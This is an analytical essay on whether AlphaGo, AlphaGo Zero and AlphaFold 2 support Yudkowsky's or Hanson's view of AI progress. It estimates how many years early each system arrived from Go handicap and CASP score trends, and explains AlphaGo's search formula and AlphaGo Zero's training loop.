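Hanson does expect AI to speed up growth, but he doubts that a single system could improve much faster than everyone else combined on a range of tasks about as broad as the economy. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical response, quotes a later statement in which he says the world economy will probably go through a transition of about a decade sometime in the next few centuries. After that, it may double every few months instead of every fifteen years, as it does now. He adds that growth has been fairly steady because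 any one innovation is usually tiny compared with the economy.

### One more tool

Computers have long been superhuman at particular tasks. They sort lists far faster than people can, and linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, finds patterns that people can't see by eye. These tools are simple and work in many fields, but they have not brought general AI close. Hanson considers AlphaGo Zero another tool of this kind and doubts that it is anywhere near the last one that general AI will need. He thinks progress averaged over all fields has been so slow that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates.

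Hanson's reason is that most useful software combines simple tools in complicated ways. An airline's booking system, for example, uses standard methods for sorting and searching, but most of the work goes into thousands of details about fares, connections and refunds. He says that when he played down architecture, he meant that it matters a lot in a simple tool but much less in a large system.

On this view, AlphaGo Zero raises the number of simple general tools from N to N + 1. One more tool would be a big step if general AI needed only a dozen, but it would hardly matter if general AI needed ten thousand and a mass of detail. AlphaGo Zero would look the same in either case, so it is weak evidence for both sides. Hanson accepts that his own view is also hard to prove wrong.

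Hanson says that the complexity of strong, broad systems would count as evidence. The human brain is arguably one such system. Until there are artificial ones, he suggests looking at the broadest systems available, even if they fall far short of human ability. A reader who leaned towards Hanson's view said they would change their mind if there were a scientific consensus that the brain is simple and uniform, or if AI systems had a long record of becoming more capable without becoming more complex.

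The brain is awkward evidence because both sides cite it. One critic of Hanson's reply argued, much as Yudkowsky did, that humans never evolved separate modules for physics or chemistry. Another reader answered that a carpenter can build a wardrobe from a toolbox that contains no wardrobe-building tool, because each tool does a small part of many jobs. So the lack of a chemistry module doesn't show that the brain runs on one general method.

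### What DeepMind built in

The psychologist Gary Marcus questioned whether AlphaGo Zero was as simple as it looked. DeepMind had described it as starting "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, treats what a mind can do as a function of four things:

$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e)$$

Here $a$ stands for the algorithms a system starts with, $r$ for its built-in ways of representing things, $k$ for its built-in knowledge and $e$ for its experience. A true blank slate would have no $r$ or $k$ and almost no $a$, perhaps just a rule for adjusting its connections after a reward, and would learn everything else from experience.

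DeepMind's programmers built a good deal into AlphaGo Zero, including the rules, the layout of the board and the tree search. They used convolutional layers, which let a network recognise the same pattern of stones anywhere on the board, and a procedure that exploited the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its meaning. They left that procedure out for chess, where it would do harm, and Marcus counts this choice as human knowledge too. Most of the AlphaGo Zero paper's seventeen authors knew Go well, including Fan Hui.

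Marcus compares this with DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games, which received only the pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves. It had no rules or tree search. He guesses that DeepMind tried it on Go, failed and never reported the failure. But if the Atari program could not have mastered Go unaltered, as he thinks likely, then AlphaGo owed part of its strength to the structure its designers added.

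This is a good objection to the phrase "tabula rasa", but a weaker one to Yudkowsky's claim, which was only that the program could do without the skill human players had accumulated. The rules of Go fit on a page, and AlphaGo Zero rediscovered by itself much of the far larger body of joseki and tactics that players had developed over centuries.

Marcus comes closer to Hanson when he predicts that each kind of task will need its own built-in machinery: tree search for board games, operations on the grammatical structure of sentences for language, geometry for understanding a scene, and some grasp of other minds for social problems. He says AlphaZero's success suggests that its methods suit two-player games with no chance and no hidden information, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The methods might fail even on another kind of game.

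Part of this prediction now looks wrong. Marcus thought that DeepMind would probably need broader built-in machinery to handle both Atari and board games. In 2019 DeepMind presented MuZero, which learned both with one algorithm. MuZero kept the tree search, but the search used a learned model of the game instead of programmed rules.

### General methods and general systems

Miles Brundage had drawn a related distinction in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published in March 2016, the day before the match with Lee Sedol. He partly agreed with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, that AlphaGo represented more general progress than Deep Blue because its techniques were general-purpose. Researchers had already applied deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards, to robots and dialogue with little or no adjustment by hand. But AlphaGo also used some hand-made features,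 and people who knew computer Go well had designed its networks and training. Brundage would have been more impressed if DeepMind had run its existing Atari program on Go and got the same result.

Brundage's main point was that the field had shown "general approaches for building narrow systems", and that this did not necessarily bring general systems much closer. A general system has to apply what it learns from one task to another, and he thought research on this had not yet had a breakthrough comparable to AlphaGo.

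AlphaZero used a general method but trained a separate network for each game. Marcus notes that a person who knows Go can also say whether a position is symmetrical, play on a board of another size or try to lose on purpose. AlphaZero could do none of these without retraining.

Brundage also said in advance that he would consider the techniques more general if they produced comparable play from self-play alone, or superhuman play in other games with the same kind of networks. Both happened within two years. This is real evidence that the method is general, and Hanson's comparison with sorting understates it. But it leaves open whether anyone could build a single system that does many things.

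### Improving by removing parts

Hanson's view allows for new tools, including very good ones, but it gives less reason to expect a program to improve when its designers remove complicated parts. Earlier game programs encoded human knowledge of a game in a complicated mixture of rules and features. AlphaGo Zero had fewer hand-made parts than its predecessors and beat them, which is the best reply to Hanson. If this kept happening in increasingly broad systems, the complexity he relies on would gradually disappear.

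One game can't establish such a trend, especially when DeepMind had changed several things at once. A reader of Hanson's reply suggested instead that neural networks had only just become practical and researchers were trying the simplest uses first. If so, later systems might grow complicated again, like other software. Deciding between these explanations would require evidence from systems that do many different things.

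### Language models as a test

Large language models are the closest thing so far to the test Hanson proposed. One trained model can translate, write programs, summarise documents and answer questions on thousands of subjects. Most of these models use the transformer, a network design that weighs how each word in a text relates to the others. Developers don't add separate modules for law or chemistry, nor do they build in the grammatical operations that Marcus expected language to need.

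Yudkowsky has said that reality turned out to be further to his side of the debate with Hanson than his own position was. In his account, Hanson expected AI to need training in many separate domains that did not generalise, whereas GPT-3 had a simpler architecture and generalised more than even Yudkowsky had predicted. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 point-by-point assessment of the debate, checked this account against the text. It found that Yudkowsky had predicted that human-level AI would work across many domains, but found no clear prediction that a simple architecture would be enough. It also could not find an argument about car design that Yudkowsky remembered making.

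Hanson's record on this point is worse. In 2008 he admired Cyc, a project whose staff were entering facts about the world by hand as logical statements, hoping the system would eventually know enough to learn for itself. Cyc's makers now claim 25 million such statements, yet language models far surpass it at almost everything. The essay sides with Yudkowsky here with little hesitation.

The essay favours Hanson on computing power. Yudkowsky had thought that a mind about as smart as a human could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, and perhaps on one from 1996. Hanson expected future AI to get its abilities mainly from vast computing resources and vast "content", his word for accumulated knowledge and skill. By the essay's figures, the computation spent on training runs doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020, and this growth was nearly always key to better performance.

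The role of content is harder to judge. AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, but language models learn from a large share of everything people have written. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* adds that programs for the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 needed human data to get started. That is true of DeepMind's StarCraft program, but OpenAI's Dota 2 program learned by self-play, so the more complicated games give mixed evidence on whether human data is needed.

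Hanson's claim that broad systems are extremely complex can be defended if the numbers a model learns count as complexity. The program that trains a language model can be short, but the trained model contains billions of these numbers, and much of what it knows must be in them. This defence supports only part of his argument, because Hanson expected people to supply the detail slowly, by building and combining many tools, and so thought that no single team could race ahead. In a language model, one training run puts most of the detail in place within months. The company still needs text and chips, which are real constraints but different from the one he described.

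The spread of the transformer also supports both men's views. It suggests that one fairly simple design can serve many purposes, as Yudkowsky's view implies. But Hanson had predicted that AI designs would converge and that improvements would then spread between projects, making it harder for one team to keep a secret lead. The 2023 essay counts this as a clear success for Hanson. Some commenters disagreed, noting that companies still train most new language models from scratch.

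The essay concludes that Hanson did a little better overall. One commenter thought Yudkowsky did better on very general architectures and short timelines, and Hanson on the importance of compute, heavy investment and large projects that sell their output. That split seems about right. Hanson was wrong about how much separate machinery a broad system would need, but the evidence against him came mostly from language models. They learn very differently from AlphaGo Zero, so his error doesn't make AlphaGo Zero strong evidence in hindsight.

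*Foom & Doom 1* argues that superintelligence will come from a different, more brain-like kind of AI, with a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet. If that is right, language models provide little evidence about how quickly that core will be found. A comment on *Foom & Doom 1* counters that several newer designs match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. If so, a new architecture is less likely to cause a jump than Yudkowsky supposed.

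### Where the three views part

Yudkowsky, Christiano and Hanson disagree about the following questions, although not always all three at once:

- **How far above the earlier trend were the results?** Yudkowsky thinks AlphaGo broke the trend in Go. Christiano expects most of the break to disappear once one allows for spending. Hanson can accept either answer, because he never denied that narrow tools can improve quickly.
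- **How much of the gain came from the method?** If compute, data and a larger team account for most of it, AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 tell us more about investment than about new ideas.
- **Did AlphaGo Zero improve because it was simpler?** Yudkowsky's case against accumulated human knowledge is much stronger if it did.
- **Do other problems share what made Go and protein structure suitable?** Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and protein researchers had decades of solved structures to learn from. Methods that depend on such advantages may not work where they are missing.
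- **Will the decisive work on general AI happen in a neglected area?** Christiano expects heavy investment to smooth progress out. Yudkowsky thinks the investment may go to the wrong place.
- **Can one advance raise ability across many fields at once?** Yudkowsky thinks it can, and Hanson expects broad ability to need many advances. A sudden rise in many unrelated abilities within one system would count against Hanson far more than another superhuman game program.

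## How far AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 stood above earlier trends

For decades before AlphaGo, Go programs played public games against strong humans, usually with a handicap. computer-go.info lists the dates and results of these games, which give a rough trend to compare AlphaGo with. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan up, and each rank is worth about one handicap stone. If professionals could give the best program six stones one year and only four a few years later, the programs had gained about two ranks.

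### Go programs before AlphaGo

Grace (2020) estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level, and they improved unevenly. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, faster processors hardly helped them between about 2000 and 2006. Unlike chess programs, which could use extra speed to search deeper, Go programs had no good use for it. Monte Carlo tree search changed that in 2006, partly because many processors can share the work.

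Go programs improved quickly over the next few years. By 2009 the first programs could hold a low dan rank on KGS, an online server where people and programs play each other. In 2011 Zen reached 5 dan there on a 26-core machine, according to *Computer Go*, an archived history of the programs. In May 2011 the program Pachi beat a 9-dan professional with a seven-stone handicap. Zen beat another in December with six stones, and in March 2012 it beat the 9-dan Masaki Takemiya twice, with five stones and then with four.

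After that the programs almost stopped improving. In March 2015 the 9-dan Cho Chikun lost to the program DolBaram at four stones, the same handicap as three years earlier, but he beat Crazy Stone at three. Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German amateur 6 dan, beat Crazy Stone 3–1 without a handicap in 2014 and Zen 3–1 in 2015.

Programmers had started trying deep neural networks in Go programs in late 2014, and results were appearing just as DeepMind announced AlphaGo. The best version of darkforest, written by two Facebook researchers, held a solid 5 dan on KGS, two or three ranks higher than a few months before. An experimental version of Zen that used neural networks briefly reached the 7-dan range in January 2016. Brundage cites both programs as evidence that progress in computer Go was already accelerating without DeepMind.

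### What people had forecast

In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated from the trend at the time and predicted superhuman play in four years. Brundage reports this forecast and counts it as one year off. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, told *Wired* that reaching that level would take about another decade. Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved one form of poker, estimated five years at most when Brundage asked him in early 2015. At a meeting about a year before AlphaGo was announced, specialists in game AI generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress.

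It isn't true that experts in general expected the win to take another ten years. Nobody had surveyed them properly, and those who predicted a decade got most of the attention afterwards. Yudkowsky's complaint that no one had publicly predicted the win a year ahead is still mostly right, because Yamashita's forecast was four years old and Bowling's was a private answer.

Yamashita was also somewhat lucky. His trend line rose steadily, but the programs stalled for most of those four years, and then AlphaGo made up the difference at once. If he had redone the calculation in 2014, he would probably have predicted a later date and been less accurate.

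### How much was hardware

Brundage thought that hardware might explain much of AlphaGo's lead. DeepMind had tested the same algorithm on different amounts of hardware. The smallest version, with 48 CPUs (ordinary processors) and one GPU (a graphics chip, which runs neural networks quickly), was rated about 2,200 Elo, which Brundage describes as only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps below the newest Zen. The largest version, with 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, was rated well over 3,000. The extra hardware alone had taken the program from amateur to professional level. Brundage could find no other program at the time that used more than about 36 CPUs.

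Sarah Constantin, in a 2017 survey of progress across AI tasks, used his figures to argue that Go might not have been a discontinuity. Each doubling of AlphaGo's hardware added roughly as many Elo points as the one before, or fewer, so on her reading the hardware DeepMind used could account for AlphaGo's strength.

DeepMind's tournament results don't fit this explanation very well, because AlphaGo clearly didn't need the cluster to beat the other programs. Each program ran on a single machine of the same specification and had five seconds a move. AlphaGo, using 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, won 494 of 495 games against the others. When it gave its opponents a four-stone handicap, it still won 77% of games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen.

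Running AlphaGo on a cluster made it surprisingly little stronger. The version that played Fan Hui used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, more than twenty times as many of each as the single-machine version, and beat that version in 77% of games. This is a difference of about 210 Elo points, slightly less than one amateur rank. The weakest and strongest setups in the hardware study were at least 800 points apart, so most of that gap must have come from going from one GPU to eight.

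Brundage's comparison also slightly disadvantages the smallest version of AlphaGo, because it had two seconds per move in the hardware study, while Crazy Stone's and Zen's ratings are based on five seconds per move.

Some older programs had also run on large machines. In 2010 the program MoGoTW ran on 512 cores of a supercomputer and still needed a seven-stone handicap to beat a 5-dan professional. The largest version of Facebook's program used 64 GPUs, eight times as many as the single-machine AlphaGo, and reached 5 dan.

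Another result bears on the same point. AlphaGo's policy network, playing with no search at all, won 85% of its games against Pachi, which was simulating 100,000 games for each move. The best earlier network of this kind had won 11%. (Brundage goes too far when he writes that AlphaGo without tree search beat every existing program. Pachi was only a 2 dan on KGS, well below Zen.)

Eight GPUs still gave AlphaGo an advantage over Crazy Stone, which used none. But Crazy Stone had no neural network to run on GPUs, much as Go programs before 2006 had no use for faster processors. A better method had made cheap hardware valuable, and it's hard to say how much of the gain came from each. The fairest test would have been to run Facebook's program and AlphaGo on identical equipment, but nobody did. Brundage himself acknowledges that AlphaGo was probably somewhat better than its predecessors on equal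 hardware.

### How many years early AlphaGo was

AI Impacts' method needs a lead and an earlier rate of progress. *New version of AlphaGo self-trained and much more efficient* (Okun, 2017) reports a talk in which David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, said the version that beat Fan Hui could give a four-stone handicap to Zen or Crazy Stone. This is a lead of about four ranks.

AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs was smaller when judged by its games against a human. Fan Hui lost all five formal games but won two of five informal ones at a faster pace, so AlphaGo won eight of the ten. By the Elo formula, this puts it about 240 points, or one rank, above him. computer-go.info treats a 2-dan professional such as Fan Hui as equal to an amateur of about 6⅔ dan, which would place AlphaGo between 7 and 8 dan. On the same scale, Zen's four-stone win over Takemiya in March 2012 made it about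 5½ dan, only a little over two ranks below AlphaGo. Ten games are very few, but games between programs of the same family may also exaggerate the gap in strength, since the stronger program can exploit the same weakness repeatedly.

There are at least three reasonable estimates of how fast Go programs improved before AlphaGo. The leading program at the end of 1997 was about 6 kyu, and Zen's win in 2012 showed a level about ten and a half ranks higher, a gain of about 0.7 ranks a year. Zen's win against a 4-dan professional at six stones in July 2010 implied a level just under 2 dan, so it gained about 2.2 ranks a year in the fast period between those two wins. Ranks on the KGS Go server give the slowest rate, one rank in about four years, since Zen was 5 dan there in 2011 and the best programs were about 6 dan just before AlphaGo.

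A lead of four ranks at 0.7 a year amounts to about five and a half years of progress. More than three and a half years had passed since Zen's win, which leaves AlphaGo about two years early. The other estimates follow in the same way, except that the KGS ones start from the 6-dan level of 2015, so there is no waiting time to subtract:

| Earlier progress used as the baseline | Ranks per year | Lead of four ranks, from games against programs | Lead judged from the games with Fan Hui |
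|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1997 to March 2012 | 0.7 | 2 years early | half a year late |
| July 2010 to March 2012 | 2.2 | nearly 2 years late | 2½ years late |
| KGS ranks, 2011 to 2015 | 0.25 | 16 years early | 7 years early |

Only one of the six estimates reaches AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, and it is based on four years in which programs improved by one rank, which is a poor basis for a rate. The estimate that AlphaGo came two years early seems the most reasonable, because it covers several changes of method. It is also close to Brundage's view that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule.

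Adjusting for hardware lowers the figures further, but the adjustment is too severe. If only the single-GPU version counts, and its lead was about one rank, AlphaGo was two years late on the long baseline and four years early on the slow one. The programs of 1997 to 2012 had also moved to faster machines, so this comparison removes hardware gains from AlphaGo but leaves them in the earlier trend.

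The size of the jump also depends on when it is measured. By March 2016 DeepMind had a version that could give the October 2015 version a three-stone handicap. If handicaps add, the newer version was seven ranks ahead of the older programs, a level it reached five to six years early on the long baseline. Anyone who first noticed computer Go when Lee Sedol lost therefore saw two large gains at once.

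These data are rough. Many of the points are single exhibition games, and the programs ran on anything from laptops to supercomputers. Players' ranks come from different national systems, and a handicap stone may not be worth the same at every level. The University of Alberta's course notes, *computer go*, describe the programs just before AlphaGo similarly, with top professionals still beating them even after giving them a three-stone handicap. The estimate of their level in 2015 is therefore fairly secure, and most of the uncertainty is about how fast programs had been approaching that level.

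### Scores on the hardest proteins

CASP's blind tests give a far better record of progress in protein structure prediction than exhibition games do for Go. The best account of the trend before AlphaFold is *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, which Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who builds prediction programs, wrote just after competing in the 2018 contest. He says that scores on the hardest targets had been basically flat for about ten years before CASP10 in 2012. They rose slightly at CASP11 and strongly at CASP12, once researchers learned to infer which parts of a protein touch from correlated changes in related sequences.

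He estimated that the first AlphaFold's gain was about 1.8 times the average gain per contest from CASP10 to CASP12. The second-best group, from Yang Zhang's laboratory, almost exactly matched that average, so the field was on trend and DeepMind was nearly one contest's progress ahead of it. He advised taking these figures "with a mountainful of salt", because they depend on only three contests and the difficulty of the targets varies. He also pointed out that the gain from CASP11 to CASP12 had been about as large but drew few headlines.

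Those ratios are enough for a rough reconstruction of the scores. The organisers' trend line for the best models, as Kryshtafovych and colleagues describe it, ends a little above 60 GDT_TS for the most difficult targets of 2018. AlQuraishi thought that two more contests at the new pace would bring the average to about 85. From a start of 60, the new pace would then be 12 or 13 points a contest and the old one about 7. Working backwards gives these approximate values:

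| Contest | Best score on the hardest targets (GDT_TS, approximate) |
|---|---|
| CASP10, 2012 | 33 |
| CASP11, 2014 | 35 |
| CASP12, 2016 | 47 |
| CASP13, 2018 (AlphaFold) | 60 |
| CASP14, 2020 (AlphaFold 2) | 85 |

The first three values could easily be off by several points. The last comes directly from the organisers, whose trend line for 2020 falls only from about 95 for easy targets to about 85 for hard ones. AlphaFold 2 therefore reached in one contest the level that AlQuraishi had thought would take two if the new pace held.

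### AlphaFold 2 against its rivals

*Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports two other often-cited figures from 2020: a median GDT_TS of 92.4, and a summed z-score of 244.0 against 90.8 for the next group. The median covers all domains (the separately folding parts of proteins that the assessors score), including easy ones, so it shouldn't be compared with the 2018 figure of 60 for hard targets.

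A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a group beats the average group on a target. AlphaFold 2 averaged more than 2.5 per domain, a very large lead over its rivals. But z-scores only compare groups within one contest, so they don't directly measure progress over the years. If every group had improved equally since 2018, the z-scores would have looked the same as before.

But the size of that lead was new. The first AlphaFold had produced the best model for about a third of the targets. AlphaFold 2 did so for 88 of 97, according to AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). On some targets, the next group's model was close to worthless while AlphaFold 2's scored nearly 90. AlphaFold 2 scored below 70 on only five domains. Two of those had experimental structures from nuclear magnetic resonance, a method that often captures proteins with no single shape. The other three belonged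 to complexes, and AlphaFold 2 had not been given their partner chains.

The assessors found the 2020 targets harder than those of previous contests, judging by how closely they resembled known structures, so easy targets can't explain AlphaFold 2's result. Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14*, a conference report by a doctoral student, adds that easier targets would have helped the other groups too. Those groups did improve, and automatic servers in 2020 did about as well as the best groups of any kind had in 2018. The rest of the field had therefore roughly caught up with the first AlphaFold in two years, partly by adopting its ideas.

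In 2018 AlQuraishi had also forecast typical scores between 70 and 90 by 2022, and he privately thought that scores above 90 for most targets would not come until the late 2020s. When he heard in 2020 that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, he guessed a median of about 80. After seeing the true figure, he wrote that he had never expected to see "a scientific advance so rapid". By his own expectations, AlphaFold 2 was about eight years early. He is only one forecaster, but he knew the field well and had already seen the first AlphaFold when he made the guess.

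### How many years early AlphaFold was

The calculation works as it did for Go, except that it subtracts the two years since the previous contest. On the hardest targets, AlphaFold 2 gained about 25 points. The record had risen by about 4.5 points a year between 2012 and 2018, and at that rate a 25-point gain would have taken between five and six years. It took two, so AlphaFold 2 arrived about three and a half years early.

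That baseline includes the first AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that was itself above the trend. Without it, the best score in 2018 would have been about 54, and the earlier rate would have been 3.5 points a year. Extending the baseline back to 2002 adds the flat decade and makes the rate much lower.

| Result | Baseline | Points per year | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, 2018 | 2012–2016 | 3.5 | 1½ |
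| AlphaFold, 2018 | 2002–2016 | 1.0 | 10½ |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | 2012–2018 | 4.5 | 3½ |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | 2012–2018, without DeepMind | 3.5 | 7 |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | 2002–2018 | 1.7 | 13 |

The first AlphaFold looks like a modest step unless the earlier trend includes the years when progress was flat. AlQuraishi's explanation supports the smaller estimate of the jump. Two academic groups, working separately, had each found part of the improvement, and he thought that without DeepMind the field might have combined their gains by the next contest, two years later.

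For AlphaFold 2, the flat years deserve less weight because progress had clearly picked up by 2016. That gives an estimated jump of roughly four to seven years' progress, short of AI Impacts' threshold of ten. But no program could have produced a ten-year jump on GDT_TS in 2020. Even a rise from 60 to 95, about as high as experimental error allows, would have been only about six years early on the 2012–2018 baseline.

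Measures of error distinguish between highly accurate predictions better than GDT_TS does. One is the root-mean-square deviation, roughly the typical distance between an atom's predicted position and its true one. AlQuraishi had expected a median of 4 ångströms by 2022, and AlphaFold 2 achieved 1.6 in 2020. Such figures depend on what one counts, and the Oxford report puts only 36% of AlphaFold 2's models within 2 ångströms. No published series of this error for the hardest targets allows a proper estimate of the jump in years, but the estimate would probably be larger than the one from GDT_TS.

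AlphaFold 2 is the more robust case. It was ahead of the trend on every baseline here, and the data behind it are better. AlphaGo arrived anywhere from two and a half years later to sixteen years earlier than the trend predicted, depending on which stretch of a noisy record one extends and whether one estimates its strength from its games against programs or against Fan Hui. AlphaGo was clearly stronger than other programs, winning 494 of 495 games against them. But it is uncertain how soon programs like Zen would have reached its level, because neural networks were already raising their ranks within months.

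## What changed between AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo differed from Crazy Stone, Zen and the other programs it beat in its two neural networks and the way it combined them with tree search. Less than two years later, DeepMind had discarded most of AlphaGo's training procedure and built a much stronger program. DeepMind's papers include several ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system, and these give the best evidence of how much each change contributed.

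### How DeepMind trained AlphaGo

DeepMind first trained a 13-layer policy network on about 160,000 games by strong players on the KGS server. The network gave each legal move a probability of being the human's next move. In the 2016 paper, Silver and colleagues report that their most accurate version predicted the human's move 57% of the time, against 44.4% for the best earlier network. That version averaged its predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, which took eight times as long, so they didn't use it in matches. With it, AlphaGo won only 5% of games against the standard program, which could examine many more positions.

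A copy of the policy network then improved by playing against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The improved copy won more than 80% of games against the original when neither used search.

The value network learned to predict the winner from a position, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). Trained on the human games, it mostly memorised them, because successive positions differ by only one stone but share the same result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it was trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The 160,000 human games contained far too few independent results, so DeepMind had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so the network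 was no longer just memorising.

AlphaGo's search also used a rollout policy to play positions out to the end of the game. This policy chose moves by matching small patterns of stones. It predicted only 24.2% of human moves, but took 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network.

The original policy network worked better than the stronger copy for suggesting moves during the search. Silver and colleagues suspect this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas the copy had learned to concentrate on one.

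### One step of the search

For each move $a$ in a position $s$, the search tree stores the policy network's probability $P$, the number of visits so far $N$, and the average result of those visits $Q$. Each simulation starts at the current position and works down the tree, always choosing the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

The second term is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as a move collects visits, so the measured results gradually outweigh the network's initial rating. The constant $c$ sets the size of the bonus and was 5 in the Fan Hui match.

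Suppose a position has three legal moves and the search has made 100 visits, so that the square root is 10:

| Move | Probability $P$ | Visits $N$ | Average result $Q$ | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 74 | 0.25 | 5 × 0.60 × 10 / 75 = 0.40 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.34 | 24 | 0.00 | 5 × 0.34 × 10 / 25 = 0.68 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.06 | 2 | −0.40 | 5 × 0.06 × 10 / 3 = 1.00 | 0.60 |

The search picks B, although A has had better results, because B has had far fewer visits than A. It continues down the tree until it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated. There it combines the value network's estimate $v$ with the result $z$ of one fast rollout:

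$$V = (1-\lambda)\,v + \lambda z$$

AlphaGo used $\lambda = 0.5$. If the value network gives 0.2 and the rollout ends in a loss, $V$ is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.4. This result lowers B's average, now taken over 25 visits, from 0 to −0.016. B's bonus also shrinks slightly, leaving B with a total of 0.64. A's total is still 0.65, so the next simulation tries A.

When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, because a few unusual evaluations can distort an average more than a visit count.

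### What each part added in 2016

Silver and colleagues removed AlphaGo's parts in different combinations and ran a tournament among the resulting programs, giving each five seconds a move on a single machine. Crazy Stone was rated 1,929 on the scale used to rate these programs.

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete program | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without rollouts | 2,177 |
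| Without the policy network | 2,077 |
| Search with the value network only | 1,655 |
| Policy network only, no search | 1,517 |
| Search with rollouts only | 1,457 |

(The searching versions without the policy network used a simple pattern-based substitute to suggest moves.)

The policy network added more points than the value network in either order, but the size of each gain depended on which was added first. Starting from rollouts alone, adding the policy network gained 959 points, and then adding the value network gained another 474. In the opposite order, the value network gained 620 points and the policy network 813.

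AlphaGo's move-prediction network contributed more than its value network, which is a little surprising because the value network was the evaluation formula that Go programs had always lacked. Without the value network, AlphaGo still won 98% of its games against Crazy Stone and kept about half of its rating lead. Other groups, including the darkforest team, were already training networks to predict moves, so rivals were closer to matching the more valuable of AlphaGo's two networks. This supports Brundage's view that the field was already speeding up.

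The individual ratings are rough. The version without the value network was rated 239 points above the version without rollouts, a gap that predicts winning about 80% of their games, but it won only 61%. The complete program's advantage is clearer, since it won at least 95% of its games against every reduced version. The value network and the rollouts seem to have made up for each other's weaknesses. The value network estimated the outcome of strong play, while the rollouts played the game out to the end, but with weak moves.

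### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search

For the version that beat Lee Sedol, DeepMind trained the value network on games that AlphaGo had played with search, instead of games that policy networks had played without it, and repeated the process several times. DeepMind later trained all of AlphaGo Zero this way.

AlphaGo Zero had one network with two outputs, a list of move probabilities $p$ and a value $v$. The network's only inputs were the stones on the board over the last eight positions and whose turn it was. AlphaGo's inputs had also included hand-made features, such as how many stones a move would capture. AlphaGo Zero's search was similar to AlphaGo's, but it used no rollouts and evaluated positions using only $v$.

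Training started with random parameters and repeated the following steps, with different machines working on them at the same time:

1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, running 1,600 search simulations before each move. The share of visits that each move receives becomes a new list of probabilities, $\pi$. Some random noise ensures that the search can try any legal move.
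2. At the end of each game, the rules determine the winner. The program stores every position with its $\pi$ and the final result $z$, which is +1 or −1 for the player to move.
3. The network trains on positions drawn from the last 500,000 games.
4. The new network plays 400 games against the best one and replaces it if it wins more than 55%.

In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues give the quantity that training tries to make small, known as the loss:

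$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the winner. If the network gave a position a value of 0.1 and the player went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The last term discourages large parameters $\theta$, which helps prevent the network from memorising its training data. Its $c$ is a small constant unrelated to the $c$ in the search formula.

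The middle term pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. In the earlier example, the network gave the three moves probabilities of 0.60, 0.34 and 0.06, but the search split its 100 visits among them in the proportions 0.74, 0.24 and 0.02. The middle term is then 0.693. It would fall to its minimum for this position, 0.644, if the network gave the same probabilities as the search.

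### Why the loop improves play

The search usually chooses better moves than the network alone because it looks ahead. A move may look natural until the search finds a strong reply three moves later. Training on the search's choices teaches the network to recognise at once moves that had taken 1,600 simulations to find. The next search starts with better move suggestions and value estimates, so it can find still stronger moves.

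AlphaGo's self-play training in 2016 made every move in a won game more likely, including the blunders, so the policy network needed a great many games to learn which moves had mattered. AlphaGo Zero's search gave the network much more precise information by providing a separate target for every position. The rules of Go also kept the self-play loop tied to the real game, because they determined who won.

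DeepMind did not publish a direct comparison of the two training methods on Go. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) compared them on Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of the board. Both methods started from the same network. Training on search results produced stronger play sooner than AlphaGo's earlier method, and it improved steadily with little difference between runs.

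Researchers call this alternation policy iteration. It provably works when a program stores a separate entry for every position. But a neural network uses the same parameters for all positions, so learning about one can damage its play in another. Silver and colleagues nevertheless found that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, without the oscillations and forgetting that earlier research had suggested.

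*ELF OpenGo* (2019), a study based on an open reimplementation of AlphaZero, found that its program learned middle-game and endgame moves at nearly the same rate. One might have expected the program to master the endgame first, where results are easiest to see, and then work backwards.

The program in the same study was slow to learn ladders, long chases across the board that beginners learn to read early, and never fully mastered them. AlphaGo Zero also learned ladders only late in training. The 2016 AlphaGo didn't have to learn them, because its programmers had built in a feature that worked out whether a ladder succeeded.

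### Where the gain in 2017 came from

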